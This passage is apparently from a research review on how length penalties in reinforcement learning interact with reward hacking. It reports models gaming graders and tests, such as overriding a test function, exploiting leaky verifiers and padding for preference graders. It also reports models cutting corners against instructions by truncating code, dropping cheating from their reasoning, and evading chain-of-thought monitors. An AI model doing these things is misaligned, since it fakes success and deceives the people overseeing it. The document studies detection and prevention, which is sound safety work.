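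Li and colleagues also tried Arora and Zanette's penalty at a twentieth of the strength. MATH500 answers were almost as short as at full strength (1,349 tokens instead of 1,265), and accuracy was still 11 points below ordinary GRPO. This is roughly what one would expect if dividing by the group's standard deviation magnifies small penalties. Arora and Zanette had found the same problem in 2025 and left the division out of their method, because including it made both length and accuracy fall sharply even at α = 0.05.

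Liu, Dong and colleagues (*DLER*, 2025) instead normalize rewards across a whole batch of problems, and combine this with a simple length cut-off and other changes to the training algorithm. They reduced output by over 70% with better accuracy than earlier methods, and argue that poor optimization, more than crude penalties, had caused the earlier losses in accuracy. Batch-wide normalization should keep the effect of small length differences small, so an exploit that is slightly shorter should gain only a slight advantage. Li and colleagues' rescaling doesn't have that effect, and under it an exploit with full marks gets the full benefit of being short.

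Two less common designs look more useful against exploits. One, from Tan and colleagues, limits how far the length term can lower a correct answer's score. It raises any correct answer that scores below the group average to the lowest positive score in the group. In the earlier example with six exploits, one honest pass and one failure, the honest pass would go from −0.10 to +0.45, level with the exploits. The shortest attempts still score highest in groups with more varied lengths, so this reduces the exploit's lead but doesn't always eliminate it.

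The other design, by Aggarwal and Welleck, appears in Zhu and Li's survey. The prompt sets a target length, and the model loses reward for missing it. In the strict version, an answer loses as much for being too short as for being too long, so a 3-step exploit would incur a heavy penalty on a task with a 40-step target. The model could avoid this penalty by padding the exploit to 40 steps.

### Looking for an exploit within reach

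Arora and Zanette prove that the best policy under their reward gives the shortest correct answer to every problem, assuming an idealized model that can learn any mix of answers. An answer counts as correct in the proof if the verifier accepts it. In the failing-test example described earlier, the shortest accepted trajectory is the 3-step one that skips the test.

For maths problems, the verifier compares a final number with the known answer, so a model can pass without solving the problem only by guessing or remembering the answer. If accuracy on new problems holds up, the model is probably still solving them. Stable accuracy would be much weaker evidence of this for a coding model that could rig its tests, because its measured pass rate would hold up, or even rise, as it cheated more. None of the maths papers above reports planting an exploit during training, so the stable accuracy they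 found is weak evidence on whether a length penalty encourages cheating.

Wu and colleagues did see a badly designed length rule change one model's behaviour in an unintended way. They had excluded every answer over 4,000 tokens from training, right or wrong, so training discouraged wrong answers under the limit but not those over it. After about 200 steps the model began producing overlong answers, almost all incorrect. Those answers didn't fool the verifier or earn any reward.

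Li and colleagues tested a setting with a real exploit, and length pressure helped there. They trained an 8B model on scores from another model that imitates human preferences. Such graders tend to overrate long answers, so a model can raise its score by padding, which makes the exploit longer than honest work. With rescaled rewards, the model improved its score as much as under ordinary GRPO while using far fewer tokens.

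Habits learned on maths may carry over to tasks that offer more ways to cheat. Wu and colleagues trained models only on maths problems, and the models also wrote shorter answers to coding problems. The researchers didn't look for cheating, so this is evidence only that brevity carries over.

After training, Arora and Zanette ran a test that comes closer than anything else in the maths papers to offering a model an illicit shortcut. They gave their 7B models about 5,000 multiple-choice questions, once without a hint and once with a hint such as "A Stanford professor believes that the answer is D". In the cases where the hint changed the model's answer to the suggested one, they searched the reasoning for words like "Stanford" or "professor". The original model mentioned the hint in 62% of these cases, and the models trained with a penalty did so in 48% to 58%.

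This result bears on whether brief reasoning is less candid, which researchers dispute. It doesn't show whether a length penalty makes models more likely to take the shortcut of following a hint, because the score covers only cases where they had already done so. The models had also never been rewarded for following a hint, so the penalty could not have favoured it.

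## A direct test of a length penalty's side effects

In early 2026, two researchers at MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, spent two weeks looking for side effects of length penalties. They trained models on maths, then gave them unrelated tasks, such as proofreading a text, editing code and answering questions that came with a hint. The experiment tests whether models that learn to be brief on maths take shortcuts on other tasks, and whether their reasoning becomes a less reliable record of what they did. It can't show whether a length penalty reinforces cheating, because the models had no exploit available during training.

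The pair trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Nemotron-Nano-8B, on about 2,400 maths problems collected by Arora and Zanette. They also used the same form of reward:

reward = accuracy × (1 − α·σ(*z*))

Accuracy is 1 or 0, *z* is the attempt's length relative to the correct attempts at the same problem, and σ is the S-shaped function described earlier. At α = 0.4, a correct attempt of average length gets a reward of 0.80, and one that is a standard deviation shorter gets about 0.89. For comparison, the pair also trained models at α = 0, where length has no effect. Their version of GRPO doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, so it doesn't magnify a small penalty.

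The main runs lasted 100 steps. One Qwen model was trained for a further 60 steps at α = 0.6, and the two stages together cut its output to about 15% of its original length. At α = 0.4, accuracy on the AIME 2025 exam showed no clear drop, but each checkpoint had only one attempt per problem, so a small loss would have been hard to detect.

### Proofreading by the paragraph

In the proofreading task, the model had to count the spelling errors in a text of about 2,500 tokens that contained one misspelled word, "independant". The original Qwen model answered correctly in 94 of 100 attempts, usually by reciting the text and checking each word. After 100 steps of training at α = 0.4, it answered correctly in 84.

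In eight of the 16 wrong answers, the trained model had checked the text one paragraph at a time and reported no errors. The number of remaining wrong answers is close to the original model's total of six, so this shortcut accounts for most of the decline. The model chose its method at the start of its reasoning, so the penalty had apparently changed how the model planned the work, as well as how many words it used to carry it out.

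The pair estimated the decline at about 2.3 standard deviations. If the two models were equally accurate, a gap that large would appear about 2% of the time. This is decent evidence, but only about one text with one mistake. The comparison was also with the original model, not with a model trained at α = 0, so the maths training itself could have caused part of the change. The penalty seems the more likely cause because checking by paragraph saves so many tokens.

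When also told to go step by step, the trained model went back to checking each word, so it had kept the skill but stopped using it by default. The model cut a corner but broke no rule, because the prompt asked for a count without saying how to get it. The shortcut produced a wrong answer that any checker would have caught.

### Code missing from the end of a class

The coding task is harder to classify. It came from the Aider refactoring benchmark, in which a model receives the code of a class (a bundle of related functions, called methods) and must turn one method into a standalone function. The model must also update any code that calls the old method and return the complete, working result.

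The pair compared the original Qwen model, a version trained at α = 0 and their most compressed version, with 50 attempts at each task. On two tasks the compressed model's accuracy fell sharply. It wrote the new function correctly and began copying out the class, but often stopped just before the place where the old method had been, leaving out everything after that point.

On both tasks, none of the missing methods called the function that had moved, so they needed no changes. The pair then reordered the methods so that a later one needed an edit, and the model's accuracy recovered completely. The model could evidently still write a long answer, but it was leaving out text that it only had to copy.

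The pair regard this as mild laziness, because the model made every change that mattered and left out only code that already existed. That seems a little generous, since the prompt asked for the full code and a user who saved the answer over the original file would lose working methods.

The omission is better described as fairly serious corner-cutting than as an exploit. It goes against an explicit instruction, which brings it close to breaking a rule. But an exploit has to satisfy the verifier, and these answers failed the benchmark. If the same task had been part of training, each truncated answer would have received no reward, and training would have discouraged such omissions.

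Whether a truncated answer counts as corner-cutting or an exploit depends on how good the tests are. Suppose a developer trained a model on refactoring tasks with tests that ran only the new function and the code that calls it. A truncated answer would then pass despite defeating the purpose of the task, and a length penalty would reward it more than a complete one. So corner-cutting can become an exploit without any change in the model's behavior if the verifier doesn't check what the model leaves out.

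The pair also asked another model to check the compressed model's chain of thought for signs that it would skip the remaining methods, and the second model found none. A developer who relied on reading the reasoning would have missed the problem, but comparing the returned file with the original would have exposed it immediately.

These two tasks show that a model trained to be brief on maths can take shortcuts in other work, but not how often it does. The two researchers expected more laziness and studied two examples closely instead of measuring it across a broad sample of tasks. Both models were also small. The larger systems that companies deploy are trained on many kinds of work at once, including tasks where incomplete answers fail. That variety might teach a model where it can safely save effort, or it might give the model more chances to save effort unnoticed.

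The other changes were modest. On 2,500 requests involving fraud or deception, the penalised models gave more terse refusals and fewer refusals with explanations. Their compliance rate barely changed, and not in a consistent direction. On 100 ordinary chat requests, a judge model flagged confident falsehoods, confusion, hostile tone and inappropriate levels of detail at similar rates with and without the penalty.

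### Does the reasoning admit to using a hint?

Developers sometimes catch a cheating model by reading its chain of thought, so it matters whether a length penalty makes that text less informative. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, lists length penalties among the reasons that monitoring could become harder over time. A model penalized for length might leave out the sentence that would have revealed the cheating.

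Researchers call a model's reasoning "faithful" if it reflects what really determined the answer. They often test this by planting a hint, like the Stanford professor's supposed preference for answer D in Arora and Zanette's experiment. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the model acknowledges this in its reasoning. Chua and Evans (2025) used a test of this kind in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* and found that reasoning models described such influences much more reliably than ordinary language models did. They cautioned that the tasks were artificial and covered only one aspect of faithfulness.

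On this test, Arora and Zanette found less candour after training with a length penalty, while the two MATS researchers found more. Both teams used about 5,000 questions from MMLU, a standard exam for language models. Arora and Zanette's lowest score, 48%, came at α = 0.1 rather than at the strongest penalty, so candour didn't fall steadily as the penalty increased. That score was still well above the 30% scored by a comparable model without reasoning training.

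Arora and Zanette's keyword search counted any mention of the hint, whereas the MATS pair had a judge model decide whether the reasoning presented the hint as grounds for the answer. Suppose the model writes that the professor favours D, says it should work the problem out independently, and then picks D. The keyword search counts this as candid, but the judge doesn't.

Both results can be true of the same model. As an invented example, suppose 100 answers switched to the hint. Before training, 60 mention the hint and 20 of those say they rely on it. After training, 50 mention it and 30 of those say they rely on it. Mentions have fallen by 10 and admissions have risen by 10. The number of answers that mention the hint without saying they rely on it has fallen from 40 to 20. A length penalty might well remove such mentions, since they take up space and don't change the answer.

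The pair checked this explanation on Arora and Zanette's own models. When they counted mentions of the hint, their results matched the original ones within the margin of error for all but one model. When they counted only answers that said they relied on the hint, the score rose with the strength of the penalty for several styles of hint. This is the most convincing part of their case because only the scoring had changed.

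They also found that the scores depended heavily on where the hint appeared in the prompt, and they had to try several positions to reproduce the earlier figures. In their main tests they put the hint in the middle of the question, which is common in other research and made the models switch most often. Because the scores are so sensitive to the hint's position, the size of any one change in candour deserves little weight.

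The better definition depends on the reader's purpose. Someone who wants to know why the model chose D is misled by reasoning that claims to have disregarded the hint. A monitor looking for problems may find even a dismissive mention useful, because it shows that the hint was there. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes research that separates these two properties and finds that a model can look faithful but still be hard to monitor if its reasoning omits a key factor.

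The pair also ran a test that doesn't depend on how a judge reads the reasoning. They showed the model its own reasoning and asked whether the hint had been a significant input. They also asked the question in reverse, to allow for models that tend to answer yes. Where the original reasoning had mentioned the hint, the penalised model was more likely to answer that it had used the hint. This held when they gave it the original model's reasoning instead of its own.

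### What the 59% figure means

One possible explanation for the increase in candor is that short answers were already more candid before the penalty. If so, the penalty could raise average candor by making short answers more common, without changing how candid answers of a given length are.

The pair tested this on Qwen3-4B by sorting the switched answers by length and measuring the share of candid ones in each band. They then calculated how candid the original model would have been if its answers had been as short as the trained model's. For the most strongly penalised version, the change in length did not explain about 59% of the increase in candour, which they called "excess" faithfulness.

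Suppose the original model is candid in 50% of its short answers and 30% of its long ones, and writes equal numbers of each. Its overall rate is 40%. If 90% of the trained model's answers are short, the original rates predict an overall rate of 48%. If the trained model's rate is actually 60%, it has risen by 20 points, and the change in length predicts 8 of them. The other 12 points, or 60% of the rise, are excess.

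The 59% is therefore a share of the increase and doesn't mean that 59% of answers were candid. It counts against the idea that the penalty only made short answers more common. As the pair point out, it doesn't establish that shorter answers caused the remaining 41%. It also doesn't show what caused the excess.

They examined backtracking as a possible cause of the increase in candour, measuring it by how often the model wrote "wait". The penalty reduced backtracking overall. But among short answers, the penalised model backtracked more than the original, and among answers of similar length, those with more backtracking tended to be more candid. They speculate that a model undecided between two answers sometimes chooses one by citing the hint. They couldn't confirm this, and they describe the increase as unexplained.

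### A broader test with mixed results

Later in the year, *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of length pressure on three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. The three kinds were a hard cut-off, the penalty developed for Kimi k1.5, and Aggarwal and Welleck's method, which sets a target length in the prompt (here 512, 1,000 or 3,000 tokens). That made 15 combinations of model and length setting. As in the MATS experiment, all the training problems were maths.

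Their measure of faithfulness, which doesn't use hints, is how much the chain of thought helps a second model predict the trained model's answers. The second model sees one case, such as a patient's medical record, along with the trained model's answer, and predicts what the trained model will answer for a similar case. It does this with and without reading the chain of thought. The score is the improvement in accuracy divided by the largest possible improvement. If the second model is right 60% of the time without the chain of thought and 72% with it, accuracy has improved by 12 points out of a possible 40, for a score of 30%.

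This score fell significantly in 11 of the 15 combinations, mainly because the trained models answered less consistently, which made their behaviour harder to predict from any explanation. On a diabetes task, one original model answered yes for every patient with glucose in the diabetic range and no for 99% of the others. After training with a 1,000-token target, it answered yes in 91% of attempts for the diabetic range, about half for the range below and a quarter for normal levels. Its answers no longer followed glucose reliably, although its reasoning still named glucose as the main risk.

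Shorter reasoning didn't always have this effect. The Kimi penalty cut one model's reasoning by 65% and raised its score from 29.8% to 33.1%. Across the 15 combinations, changes in faithfulness correlated much more strongly with changes in consistency than with changes in length.

Inconsistent answers also complicate the hint tests. A model that often changes its answer will sometimes switch to the hinted option by chance, and then there is no influence from the hint for its reasoning to mention. Arora and Zanette's score counts every switch as caused by the hint, so if their penalised models had become less consistent, some of the apparent drop in how often they acknowledged the hint could be noise. The same problem would have lowered the MATS pair's scores, which makes the increase they found a little more impressive.

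Lewis-Lim and colleagues ran a separate test closer to the hint experiments. They added cues such as a user's political views or a statement that most colleagues favour a particular diagnosis. A monitor that could read only the reasoning then had to tell whether the cue had changed the answer. The score for this task runs from 0 to 1 and adjusts for answer changes that happen by chance. With users' views, no trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original, even though some wrote 70% less. With the medical cues, most scores fell by 0.1 or less, but at the 512-token target all three models' scores fell by more than 0.2.

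The failures at that target took two forms. One model often stopped mentioning the cue. In 40% of its answers that matched the cue, the monitor judged that the model had ignored it, up from 6% before training. Another model still mentioned the cue but presented it as agreeing with a conclusion the model had reached on clinical grounds. Such cases rose from 11% to 37%. A keyword search would count those answers as candid, but a judge looking for reliance on the cue probably wouldn't. This is the reverse of what the MATS pair saw, so the choice of definition can't explain the whole disagreement.

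The training methods may explain some of the difference. The target-length method deducts points from wrong answers as well as right ones, and at 512 tokens it pushes the model towards a short length whatever the question. The Kimi penalty, which did little harm on the monitoring test, is more like the one that Arora and Zanette and the MATS pair used, because it compares attempts at the same problem. However, Lewis-Lim and colleagues compared their models only with the originals, not with models trained without length pressure. They cite earlier research in which ordinary reinforcement learning at first made reasoning more faithful, so training alone could have changed these scores. The MATS pair's α = 0 models, which were trained without a length penalty, help separate the penalty's effect from that of training.

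On current evidence, a moderate length penalty doesn't reliably make a model less likely to acknowledge hints in its reasoning, but extreme compression can. None of these tests involved a model that had learned to cheat during training and had something to gain from leaving the cheating out of its reasoning.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues summarise two other studies of length penalties. Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) predicted that length penalties would make reasoning harder to monitor, and confirmed this on toy tasks by penalising reasoning above a fixed length. MacDermott and colleagues (2025) penalised the number of words and found no consistent effect on monitoring, but their models learned to reason in Chinese. Chinese text has no spaces between words, so a simple word counter would presumably count very few.

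That trick is closer to an exploit than anything the MATS pair found. The models lowered their measured length without necessarily reasoning less, and they gamed the penalty rather than the verifier that judged their answers. A developer can largely prevent this by counting tokens, as the MATS pair did. The trick also shows that a length penalty adds another measurement to the reward, which a model can learn to game even on tasks where it can't fake the answer.

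## When cheating is shorter than honest work, and when it is longer

As the earlier arithmetic showed, a length penalty mainly favours exploits that are shorter than honest work, so it matters how long real exploits are. Among the many cheating models that researchers have trained or observed, some exploits take fewer tokens or steps than honest work and some take more. Others need very little reasoning, but the models still write a full page of it.

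### Cheating behind a full page of working

In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), Wang, Joshi and colleagues trained language models on maths and coding problems with deliberate loopholes. In one maths set-up, the correct answer appeared in front of the question, where it looked like a problem number. In the other, the verifier accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer. In one coding set-up, the prompt included a full solution, with instructions that the model should not use it and should admit to cheating if it did. In the other, the verifier passed any program that contained the word "else".

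The models learned to use these loopholes, and their reasoning often looked innocent. One model worked through a chessboard puzzle, got 2, and then found a reason to change its answer to 0, the number planted in front of the question. Another completed a calculation, got 22, and answered −22. To detect cheating, the researchers replaced the planted answer with a wrong one, or graded the response again after fixing the verifier's loophole. They counted a response as a hack if it passed only with the loophole.

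Their detection method, TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation), measures how early in its reasoning a model could already have earned the reward. It cuts off a finished chain of thought at several points. After each cut, it makes the model answer immediately, five times for a maths problem, and averages the reward from the leaky verifier. The TRACE score is the area under the curve of average reward against the share of the reasoning kept.

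As an invented example, suppose TRACE keeps 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the reasoning. An honest model might earn average rewards of 0, 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1, for an area of about 0.33. A model that gets the answer from the problem number might earn 0.8 with no reasoning and 1 at every other level, for an area of about 0.98. TRACE flags a response if its score is above the average for the same model before reinforcement learning, when it presumably wasn't cheating.

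Wang and colleagues compared TRACE with a monitor, a larger model that read the reasoning for signs of cheating. They scored both with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a detector catches most of the cheating and raises few false alarms. For a 3B model trained with planted answers, TRACE scored close to 1.0 on maths, while the monitor levelled off at about 0.7. On code, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the monitor less than 0.1.

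*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) later tested models that were still learning to cheat. The maths results were weaker than in the earlier test, with TRACE scoring at most 0.53 and the monitor at most 0.43 in the early steps of training. The code results were about the same as before. Low effort is therefore a real sign of cheating, but a much clearer one once the model cheats most of the time.

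### What a token penalty would act on

As training went on, the length of the chain of thought changed in much the same way in the cheating model as in the honest one, while the TRACE score rose sharply only in the cheating one. The cheating model needed less reasoning but didn't write noticeably less. The reward had no length penalty, so training put little pressure on the model to shorten its responses. Responses did have a hard limit of 1,024 tokens in maths and 600 in code, but the limit didn't lower the reward for responses that stayed within it.

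A length penalty depends on how much text a model writes, not on how much effort the answer took. If Wang and colleagues had added one, it would at first have reduced the reward for cheating and honest attempts by about the same amount. The penalties would differ later, because a model that already has the answer can delete its working and still pass, whereas an honest model that deletes too much starts to fail.

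With the penalty strength of 0.4 from the earlier arithmetic, two passing attempts at 70% of the maximum length earn 0.72 each, even if one is a hack. If training then shortens both to 10%, each pass earns 0.96, but only the cheating model is likely to keep passing. Comparing the lengths of hacks and honest solutions before adding a penalty would miss this, because it doesn't measure how short the hacks could become. This is a prediction, since none of these models was trained with a length penalty.

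One model, the smallest at 1.5 billion parameters, learned to write programs containing "else" and stopped producing a chain of thought, even without a length penalty. TRACE and the monitor both need some reasoning to examine, so neither could assess this model, and the researchers left it out of that comparison. If a length penalty pushed larger cheating models the same way, these methods would fail on them too, though a developer could notice without a detector that a model had stopped explaining its answers to hard problems.

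The researchers also made one loophole harder to use by replacing the planted answer, 12, with "3×3+3" or a longer calculation of up to three steps. A 7B model took longer to learn the exploit as the number of steps increased, but its reward eventually came close to the maximum in every version. A 72B monitor could catch the more complicated versions because the model had to write out the calculation, but it often missed the use of the direct hint. This fits the earlier conjecture that a length penalty would favour exploits that need no deliberation, and suggests those are also the hardest to detect.

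### Shortcuts that make the answer shorter

Short answers can be the result of a shortcut rather than the reason for it. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained models at Meta to decide whether content broke the company's policies. They prompted the models to go through the policies step by step and then give a verdict. When the reward depended mainly on whether the verdict matched the correct label, explanations shrank from about 250 words to under 50, and some were almost empty.

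That reward had no length penalty. The model could apparently earn it without writing a review, so training did nothing to preserve the review. The training algorithm may also have contributed to the collapse, since Liu and colleagues changed how it handled rewards to reduce a length-related bias. The collapse, which they call reward hacking, is closer to corner-cutting, because the model skipped only the review and its verdicts still had to be right.

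The shorter explanations also made quality look better than it was by one measure, the rate of factual errors. That rate fell during training mostly because the model made fewer factual statements that could be wrong.

A standard length penalty would have pushed the explanations in the same direction. Liu and colleagues instead rewarded explanations within a target range of lengths. On one task, this raised one model's F1 score for spotting violations from 0.47 to 0.54, with wide and overlapping margins of error, and left another's at 0.49. When they also had a judge grade the reasoning against a checklist, the scores rose to 0.60 and 0.61. The length reward alone helped less, presumably because a model can fill the required length without reviewing anything.

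*BalCapRL* (2026) describes a similar problem in training models to caption images. A caption loses credit for describing things that aren't in the picture, so a model can game the reward by mentioning less. Without a length term in the reward, captions became shorter than before training, and one measure of their detail and accuracy fell. A minimum length of half the reference length largely solved the problem, but a maximum length didn't.

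### Exploits that pad the answer

When the grader is a model that imitates human preferences, the exploit is often longer than honest work, as Li and colleagues found in the experiment described earlier. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*, saw this at Tencent when they trained models on open-ended requests such as writing and conversation. Answers grew rapidly during training, while the thinking before them stayed about the same length.

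Their penalty has two parts. The first penalizes the answer's length once it passes 1,024 tokens. The second penalizes the amount by which the answer is longer than the thinking, once that gap exceeds 512 tokens. A 3,000-token answer loses 3.5 points after 500 tokens of thinking but 1.5 points after 3,000, so the model can reduce its penalty by two points by writing 2,500 more tokens of thinking.

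This length penalty can reward a longer trajectory. With it, thinking and answers grew longer together, and the answers stayed shorter than they did without it. But the comparison covered only length, so it shows that the penalty curbed padding but doesn't show that the answers improved. A model could presumably game this penalty by padding its thinking.

The penalty was not enough on its own either. When Zeng and colleagues trained a model only on open-ended requests, with the penalty in place, its thinking and answers suddenly got much longer after about 50 steps, and the researchers stopped the run at around step 150. The length grew gradually when they mixed in maths and science problems whose answers a program could check.

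*AffectGPT-RL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a cleaner comparison. Its model takes a video clip and lists the emotions a person in it shows. The scoring method treats synonyms as a single word, so adding "joyful" after "happy" doesn't lower the score, and each extra word is another chance to match the correct list. The model learned to produce long lists of overlapping emotions.

They tried three penalties, each multiplying the reward by a fraction when the list is longer than the correct one. The table shows how much of the reward remains for an eight-word list when the correct list has four words, and the trained model's score on a separate test set.

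| Penalty | Reward kept by the eight-word list | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 68.39 |
| Loosest | 67% | 68.05 |
| Middle | 50% | 67.79 |
| Strictest | 20% | 67.60 |

All three penalties stopped the overlong lists and lowered the test score by less than one point. The actual harm may be even smaller, because the test used the same scoring method that the long lists exploited. The strictest penalty also caused what Lian and colleagues call reward degradation, so they recommend the other two. This is good evidence that a length penalty can remove an exploit, though this one was easy to remove because it consisted entirely of extra words.

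Limiting length works less well if the grader doesn't process the excess text. *CoRe* (2026) describes a model that rewrites search queries for a video service. It learned to add clauses covering several things the user might have meant, because the system that scored relevance gave slightly higher scores to queries with more matching keywords. That system processed each query only up to a fixed limit, so the model wasn't penalised for anything beyond it. The developers therefore added a penalty for exceeding a target length and another for reaching the limit.

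Longer output isn't always padding, either. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), reinforcement learning raised a model's score from 22.8 to 24.6 on a test of learning from supplied documents, and made its reasoning and answers much longer. The researchers suspected reward hacking and repeated the training with a penalty on reasoning beyond 8,000 tokens. The model then scored 20.9, lower than before reinforcement learning, so at least some of the extra text had been useful.

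### How long an agent's exploit takes

A model can also pad its work with extra actions. A small code-repair experiment at Stanford trained a controller to choose among eight actions, such as editing, running tests and stopping, while a separate 7B model wrote the code. One version of the reward added small bonuses for good habits, including running the tests after an edit and writing new ones. The controller learned to keep collecting these bonuses and rarely chose to stop, although it had to stop to earn the reward for a working repair. Its attempts averaged 14.5 steps, and in all five training runs the final controller solved none of the held-out problems.

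Under a reward with a cost penalty and no bonuses, runs averaged 5.2 steps. The shorter runs can't be credited to the penalty alone, because the reward that led to farming had bonuses and no penalty, and the experiment never combined the two. At the strength used, the penalty might not have stopped the farming, since it subtracted 0.01 for each test run while the bonus for the first test run after an edit was 0.02. The fair comparison is with a reward that had neither feature. Adding the penalty to that reward shortened runs from 6.4 steps to 5.2 and raised the share of problems solved from 74% to 78%, a difference small enough to be chance.

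Exploits that make a failing attempt pass replace work instead of adding to it, but a run that contains one need not be short. *BenchShield* (2026) found reward hacking in 314 of the 456 agent runs it examined. The agents typically did legitimate work first and turned to an exploit partway through, and 80 of the runs contained more than one exploit. In such a run, a length penalty would apply to the honest work as well as the exploit. It would favour cheating over finishing the job properly only if the exploit took fewer steps than the work it replaced, and it would most favour a model that skipped the honest work and cheated from the start.

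Finding an exploit can take much longer than using it. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played ten games of Wordle in a row, remembering earlier games, where the solution was hidden but could be found. The three models that cheated often needed several games to discover that the solution was accessible. After cheating in one game, they almost always cheated again.

Those models relied on their memory rather than on weight updates. But reinforcement learning could have a similar effect if it turned an exploit that a model had to search for into one it used immediately. The first successful hack might then be longer than honest work and the thousandth much shorter. A length penalty would discourage the early searching and reward the later habit, so a penalty applied from the start of training might work better than one introduced after the model had found the exploit, though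 nobody appears to have tested this.

An exploit can save far more work on a long task. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) gave agents 20 software projects that would take an expert between 40 and 400 hours, such as rebuilding a large program in another language. The median run used 7.6 million tokens, counting the history resent at each step. In 10.2% of 1,300 runs, the agent submitted work containing a deliberate attempt to bypass the verifier, but the benchmark's defences caught every attempt.

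The same model could behave differently depending on the software that ran it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 used a median of 4.8 million tokens per run in OpenAI's own coding tool and 0.4 million in a simpler open-source one. Reward hacking accounted for 24% of the failures examined with OpenAI's tool and 57% with the simpler one. This fits the idea that cheating runs are short, but the software could also have caused both differences. Short runs don't necessarily involve cheating, since Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 also used fewer tokens in the simpler tool (4.4 million instead of 21.9 million) but submitted only one exploit in 200 runs across both tools.

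Averages across different tasks can even make cheating look longer than honest work when it is actually shorter. This can happen if models cheat more often on long tasks. Thaman found that models generally cheated more as the honest task grew from two steps to seven, though the later steps were also harder for the agent to check on its own.

Cheating can be shorter than honest work on every task and still take more steps on average across tasks. Suppose an agent makes 100 successful attempts at each of two tasks. On the easy one, honest work takes 10 steps and the exploit takes 6, and the agent cheats in 10 attempts. On the hard one, honest work takes 60 steps and the exploit takes 40, and the agent cheats in 50. Across both tasks, the exploits average about 34 steps and the honest attempts about 28. But GRPO compares attempts only with others at the same task, so a length penalty would favour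 cheating on both. Whether the penalty favours cheating depends on how long the exploit takes compared with an honest solution to the same task, in whatever unit the penalty measures.

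## Coding models that rig their tests

Models can learn to cheat even when the reward doesn't depend on length. The clearest example is a December 2025 experiment, *Steering RL Training*, in which a small language model could replace the function that evaluated its code.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on 992 medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews. The training software graded each answer by calling a function that contained the tests. The researchers left a loophole. If an answer defined its own function with the same name, the software ran that one instead. The prompt mentioned the function's name but didn't tell the model that it could replace the function. An answer counted as a hack if it passed the model's own tests but failed the real ones.

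Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. After 200 steps of GRPO, it hacked in about 79%. In another 14% it solved the problem correctly but still replaced the function, so about 93% of answers contained an attempt to hack. The hacking took 80 to 100 steps to emerge. When the researchers trained the same model without the loophole, it hacked in roughly 0% of answers.

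The reward had no length term. A correct answer earned 3 points, and correctly formatted code earned another half a point. Answers were limited to 1,536 tokens, but average length passed 1,000 tokens only in an unusual run, so the limit probably cut off few answers. A model can therefore learn to rig its tests without efficiency pressure.

At the start, the model could solve only about 20% of the training problems, so the experiment resembles the hard task in the earlier arithmetic, where an exploit that nearly always passes has a large lead even without any penalty. The exploit was rare at first. With 256 answers per step, an attempt would have appeared only about once every four steps. But the model wrote 16 answers to each problem, and if one hack passes while the other 15 answers fail, GRPO gives the hack a score of +3.87, the highest possible in a group of 16.

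*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) trained the same model in three environments with loopholes (coding, medical chat and biographies). Hacking emerged in all three, although a hack never earned more reward than a correct solution.

### What stopped the cheating, and at what cost

*Steering RL Training* also compared ways of preventing the hack. Most relied on a monitor that flagged suspicious answers. The researchers either penalised the flagged answers or left them out of training.

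When the monitor was always right, penalties kept hacking at about 0% and screening kept it to 0.9%. Both models also became better at honest programming than the one trained without the loophole, which surprised the researchers. Screening worked slightly less well because the model could still learn from correct answers that replaced the test function. Attempts to replace the function became more common, and a few full hacks occurred alongside them.

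Less accurate monitors sometimes failed. With a monitor that was right 90% of the time, the average hacking rate was still 15% under penalties, because one run learned the exploit. The penalty was too small to prevent this. A flagged hack kept the half point for formatting and an undetected one earned 3.5, so hacks averaged 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 points, more than the 0.5 for an honest wrong answer. A penalty of 4 points would have lowered that average to −0.1, but it would also have punished honest answers more severely when the monitor wrongly flagged them.

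When Claude Haiku 4.5 served as the monitor, it caught 85% to 95% of the hacks but raised so many false alarms that it was right about only half of all answers. Penalties based on its judgements still gave some protection, but the false alarms meant the model learned much less about programming. A probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, worked better. It was right only 80% of the time during training, but penalties based on it reduced hacking to 0%.

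In one run that used Claude Haiku for screening, the average answer grew to over 1,000 tokens and the model learned to hack. The monitor was much worse at judging long answers, so the model may have been learning to evade it by writing longer ones. A length penalty would have made that harder.

The researchers also tried inoculation prompting. They trained the model with a prompt that encourages hacking and then removed the prompt, hoping the model would hack only when it was present. In some runs the model rarely hacked afterwards, and in others it nearly always did. *Countdown-Code* (2026) had much more success with two similar models, which hacked nearly 100% of the time with the prompt and almost never without it. Its prompt spelled out the loophole. In *Steering RL Training*, a prompt that spelled out the loophole also gave the best protection, but it reduced programming performance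 the most.

### Why other Qwen models learned so slowly

*Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes a much less successful attempt to make Qwen 3 models cheat. The group built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Each kind had its own flawed verifier, and a secure verifier checked for real solutions. The group tried many forms of reinforcement learning, mainly on the 8B and 14B models, but hacking grew very slowly unless the prompt asked the models to look for exploits. In one run, the gap between the two verifiers' rewards grew about a fifth as fast as the reward itself. Some of that gap came from honest but buggy programs that passed weak tests.

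The group then fine-tuned models on examples of 13 exploits and tested them on the other 13. When asked to hack, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the new exploits. When not asked, GPT-OSS still used them in about 25% of cases and Qwen in under 5%. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen 3 models don't readily generalise a habit of hacking from one problem to another.

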